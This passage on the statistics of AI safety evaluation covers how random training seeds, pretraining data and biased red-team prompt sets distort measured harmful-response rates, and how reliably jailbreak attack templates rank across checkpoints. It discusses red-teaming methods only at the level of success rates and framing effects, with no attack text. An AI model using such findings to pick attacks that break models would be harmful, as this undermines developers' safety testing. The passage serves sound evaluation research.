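A comparison usually involves one old checkpoint (a saved version of a model) and one new one. This is enough to decide whether to release the new checkpoint, but not to conclude that the new training method is better. Training involves randomness, such as the order of the examples, so the same method could have produced a safer or less safe model.

Across Chang and colleagues' 150 models, the pretraining data accounted for 49% of the variance in harmful rates, the particular pretraining run for 32% and the order of the post-training examples for 19%. A single model's harmful rate typically differed by 3.4 points from the average for its pretraining data. When the team compared two pretraining datasets using one model from each, the difference in harmful rate had the wrong sign 23.4% of the time, judged by the averages of all six models for each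 dataset.

A developer who starts both methods from the same base model avoids the variation between pretraining runs. Based on the shares above, the order of the post-training examples alone would still give a standard deviation of about 2 points for one checkpoint and 3 points for the difference between two. These figures are only a rough guide to current systems because the models had at most one billion parameters. The automated judge also gave an average harmful rate of 53%, compared with 28% in an audit with human labels.

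Other studies of repeated training found different amounts of variation. The most extreme case in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) was a small Llama model whose harmfulness score was 0.73 or 0.82 depending on the random seed, though this was ordinary fine-tuning, not safety training. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (2026) reports an eight-point difference in harm score between two runs of the same safety method, but some of this came from randomness in the responses. By contrast, *HARC* reports that its main safety gains held up across three seeds.

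The kind of prompt that most often breaks a model can also change between training runs. Chang and colleagues ranked 91 attack templates by how often they broke each model. The top template was the same in 67% of pairs of models that differed only in the order of the post-training examples, and in 27% of pairs from different pretraining runs on the same data. Each template had only 5 to 24 prompts, so some of these changes were probably noise. Still, a category that looks best for one pair of checkpoints may not look best for another.

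The variation between training runs can be reduced by adding runs, but not by adding prompts. A developer could train two old and two new checkpoints with different seeds, choose a category using one old–new pair, and measure the effect with the other pair on held-out prompts. This would test whether the effect comes from the method or is specific to the first pair.

### Prompts that do not represent the population

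A red-team set is rarely a random sample from the wider population of prompts. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that an attack success rate can be interpreted only if the evaluation specifies which harmful requests it is meant to represent and how common each kind is.

The instructions given to red-teamers affect which prompts enter the set. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026) used an AI attacker to make 22,500 attacks under 45 versions of the instructions. The attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples and less often when they defined the harm explicitly. If the team writing fraud prompts gets examples and the team writing extremism prompts gets definitions, the two categories could differ for reasons unrelated to fraud or extremism.

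Collecting more prompts of the same kind doesn't correct a biased sample, as an experiment by Kawano and colleagues shows. They oversampled responses that users had rejected in PRISM, their dataset of user satisfaction ratings, which produced a bias about as large as that of a typical online opt-in survey. As the samples grew, the average error stayed about the same, while the 95% intervals narrowed around the wrong value and missed the true value more often.

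The estimated effect of a safety change can be biased if the prompts it helps with are more likely to enter the red-team set. Suppose the old model has a 20% chance of answering any fraud request harmfully, and the change eliminates harmful answers to half of all fraud requests but has no effect on the other half. The true effect is a reduction of 10 percentage points. If the requests it helps with are twice as likely to enter the red-team set, the estimate averages 13.3 points. With 30 prompts, the 95% interval still contains the true effect about 93% of the time, because the interval is wide compared with the 3.3-point bias. With 3,000 prompts, the interval is much narrower and contains the true effect only about 3% of the time.

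Adding an automated judge's predictions for every response in the population doesn't fix this bias, because the sample also gives a biased estimate of the judge's errors. Weighting can fix it if the developer knows how likely each prompt was to enter the set, but Kawano and colleagues point out that the developer can't confirm those probabilities from the labeled data. Yuan and colleagues drew their prompts from ChatGPT traffic, which is closer to what users write, but their results still depend on how they identified the safety-related requests.
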